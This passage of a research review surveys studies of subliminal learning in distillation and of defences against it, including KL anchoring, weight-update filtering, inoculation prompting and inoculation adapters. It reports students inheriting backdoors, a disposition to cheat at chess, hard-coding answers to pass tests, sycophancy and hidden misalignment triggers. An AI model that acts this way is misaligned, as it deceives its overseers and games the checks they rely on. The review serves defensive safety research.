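Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it doesn't require any of these shared properties. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required such long training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiments also mostly covered animals, trees and colors.

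Part of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. When the researchers replaced the numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, students that shared the teacher's base model kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo.

Larger chat models can also pass traits to different models, but only weakly. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent. Distilling into an unrelated model therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. A student that starts from a partly noised copy of its teacher still shares some of the teacher's weights, and no one has tested how much protection the noise gives.

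### More than a fondness for owls

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a fixed shift in its activations, like the shifts researchers use to steer models. Preferences that such a shift could not produce, such as a liking for raccoons or giraffes, did not transfer. This explanation would limit subliminal learning to fairly simple traits.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found transfers that a single shift reproduces poorly. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, while the best shift they could find reached 48.8 percent. They trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences answered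 in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names. They also steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Training on seemingly unrelated text can therefore pass on capabilities, backdoors and dispositions.

Some of these results required the student to learn from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, not just from the tokens the teacher wrote. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) also reports that backdoors affecting refusal transferred weakly when the student learned from the teacher's text and more strongly when it learned from the probabilities, whereas knowledge of benchmark questions could transfer through text.

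### The teacher matters more than the text

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training a student on a misaligned teacher. In ordinary SFT, the student trains on the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, it also learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities at every token of those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only supplies the probability of each token the student chose. For the general prompts, the researchers removed the teacher's misaligned answers before training. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Llama 3.1 8B students. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3 percent of the time, and the original model 6.7 percent.

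| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

On-policy training forgets less than SFT, but here it passed on at least as much misalignment on general prompts. Discarding the student's own misaligned answers during training made no difference. Students gave misaligned answers 21.8 percent of the time even when the training text was the benchmark's correct solutions to the mathematics problems and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probabilities for that text.

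To separate the teacher's influence from the text's, Askin and colleagues had one misaligned Qwen3 14B model write the answers and another supply the probabilities. When a model trained to be a harmful medical tutor did both, the student was misaligned on 65.2 percent of medical tutoring questions. The rate was 5.0 percent when the medical tutor wrote the text and a model trained on harmful sports summaries supplied the probabilities. It was 61.5 percent when the sports model wrote the text and the medical tutor supplied the probabilities. Screening the text is therefore a poor safeguard when a student learns from a teacher's probabilities, and the developer has to know that the teacher is aligned.

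If the student's starting model lacks the trait, a KL anchor to that model can limit how much of the trait the student acquires. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, applied a strong anchor during the first pass through the data and then gradually relaxed it. They trained five models on mathematical reasoning written by teacher models with a favorite animal. Ordinary training raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.32 percentage points, while anchored training raised it by 0.85. Mathematics scores rose by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with anchored training, although Llama 3 8B gained 7.3 points less with the anchor. Anchoring late in training worked less well because the student had already begun to acquire the trait.

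*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that does not require knowing which trait to remove. It compares the weight updates from training on several datasets generated by the same teacher model. The datasets cover different tasks but carry the same trait, so the method removes the direction that the updates share. In tests on animal preferences, this suppressed the trait with almost no loss of task performance.

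### Inoculation prompting

When developers can see an unwanted trait in the training data but can't separate it from what is useful, they can use inoculation prompting. They add a request for the trait to the training prompts, then leave it out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

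Tan and colleagues illustrate the method with grade-school mathematics problems whose answers they rewrote in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversations too. The researchers then trained a new model on the same answers, with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without that instruction, this model replied in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with normal capitalization.

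The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. Suppose the model would begin an answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. Since SFT pushes less on tokens that are already likely, the instruction cuts the push toward Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the push toward them stays strong.

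Two experiments support this account. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and then found that the prompt "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching prompt about Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the bad behavior before training. In four of five comparisons, the prompts that brought it out more strongly also tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

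The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on answers that exploited flawed grading, and on unpopular tastes in art and music, and each made it broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts removed nearly all the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow habits. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in RL on Anthropic's production tasks.

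Wichers and colleagues tested whether models still learn the useful part of the data. They trained the base version of Qwen 2 7B only on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. In another test, Gemma 2B learned arithmetic from conversations in which the assistant praised a user who was always right. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong solutions later, but slightly reduced its accuracy. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

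### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model may have learned to misbehave only when its prompt resembles the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues' study of conditional misalignment found that the inoculation prompt itself brought the misalignment back, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues also found that a model inoculated during training on insecure code became misaligned when told "You write secure code". Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

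Riché and Warncke, cited in *Inoculation Adapters*, argue that training with any fixed prompt can tie everything the model learns to that prompt, including the useful part. Some of inoculation's apparent success would then come only from testing the model under a different prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant training prompts worked much less well in both original studies.

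A model can give misaligned answers to a suspicious prompt even before fine-tuning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested a Qwen model that was inoculated during fine-tuning on unpopular tastes. When asked to express such tastes, the model gave answers rated as misaligned 5.7 percent of the time, compared with 19.2 percent for the original model before fine-tuning. An evaluator who had not tested the original model might have attributed the misaligned answers to the fine-tuning.

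Inoculation also depends on the model following the instruction. According to Riché and Warncke, it has only weak effects on base models because they follow instructions unreliably. The Qwen 2 result is a partial exception, since the inoculation prompts reduced the cheating that this base model learned even though none of them made it cheat before training. The training used a chat format and may have taught the model to follow instructions. A prompt also doesn't help against an ability the model doesn't have yet or behavior it refuses to produce. The developer must know about the trait in advance to describe it.

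### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They first train the adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. Then they freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the task data, which contain both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Since the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less toward it. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

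In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not in the cipher. No prompt could make the model write in a cipher it had never learned, and inoculation prompting failed. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French, although it had seen no unencoded French in training, and it did not reliably learn the cipher. In another test, the researchers trained a base model on answers that were both sycophantic and in capitals. Inoculation adapters were the only method that even partly prevented the sycophancy.

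The adapters also left fewer hidden triggers. In three setups where inoculation prompting had created such triggers, the researchers found none with the basic version of the adapter. They also ran an automated search for other prompts that brought out misalignment, and it turned up no misbehavior beyond the original model's. One reason may be that the model learned to misbehave with the first adapter present, and users can't restore that adapter with a prompt.

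The basic version lost more of the wanted trait than prompting did. Two variants let training weaken the frozen adapter for some inputs. They kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less and left more triggers. Averaged over nine setups, the adapters had the best balance, but the confidence intervals are too wide to say by how much.

### Traits the base model already has

Inoculation is designed to stop a model from acquiring a trait, and the way Riché and colleagues score one of their comparisons reflects this. They define the strength of suppression as

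(U_ordinary − U_method) / (U_ordinary − U_before),

where U is how often the model shows the unwanted trait after ordinary training, after training with the method, and before either. Suppose that a model flatters users 20 percent of the time before training, 60 percent after ordinary training and 20 percent after training with an inoculation adapter. The method gets a perfect score of 1, and the model still flatters one user in five.

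Nothing about how inoculation works suggests it would do more. It makes the trait likely during training, which weakens the pressure to strengthen the trait but creates no pressure to reduce it. Inoculation may even depend on a persona the model already has, since a prompt about a malicious assistant can work only if the model knows how to play one, and training leaves that persona in place. Well-behaved teachers have had similar results so far. Askin and colleagues used them to bring misaligned students back to nearly the original model's rate of misalignment, which undoes what fine-tuning had added.

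Distillation into a new network is different because the student never has the base model's weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it removed abilities that came from pretraining. Removing a pretrained disposition this way would require a teacher that doesn't show it on any of the text used for distillation. That is harder than suppressing a teacher's Korean, because a teacher that predicts ordinary web text well must also predict the flattery and threats in it. A developer could distill only on the assistant's side of conversations, but the student would then miss much of what pretraining teaches.

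A developer who controls pretraining can also use a method that resembles inoculation. Tan and colleagues cite Korbak and colleagues (2023) and Maini and colleagues (2025), who added descriptions to the pretraining text and obtained better-behaved models. Labeling a passage as abusive could let a model learn what abuse looks like without treating abuse as a normal way to write. But as with an inoculation prompt, the label might later bring the behavior back.
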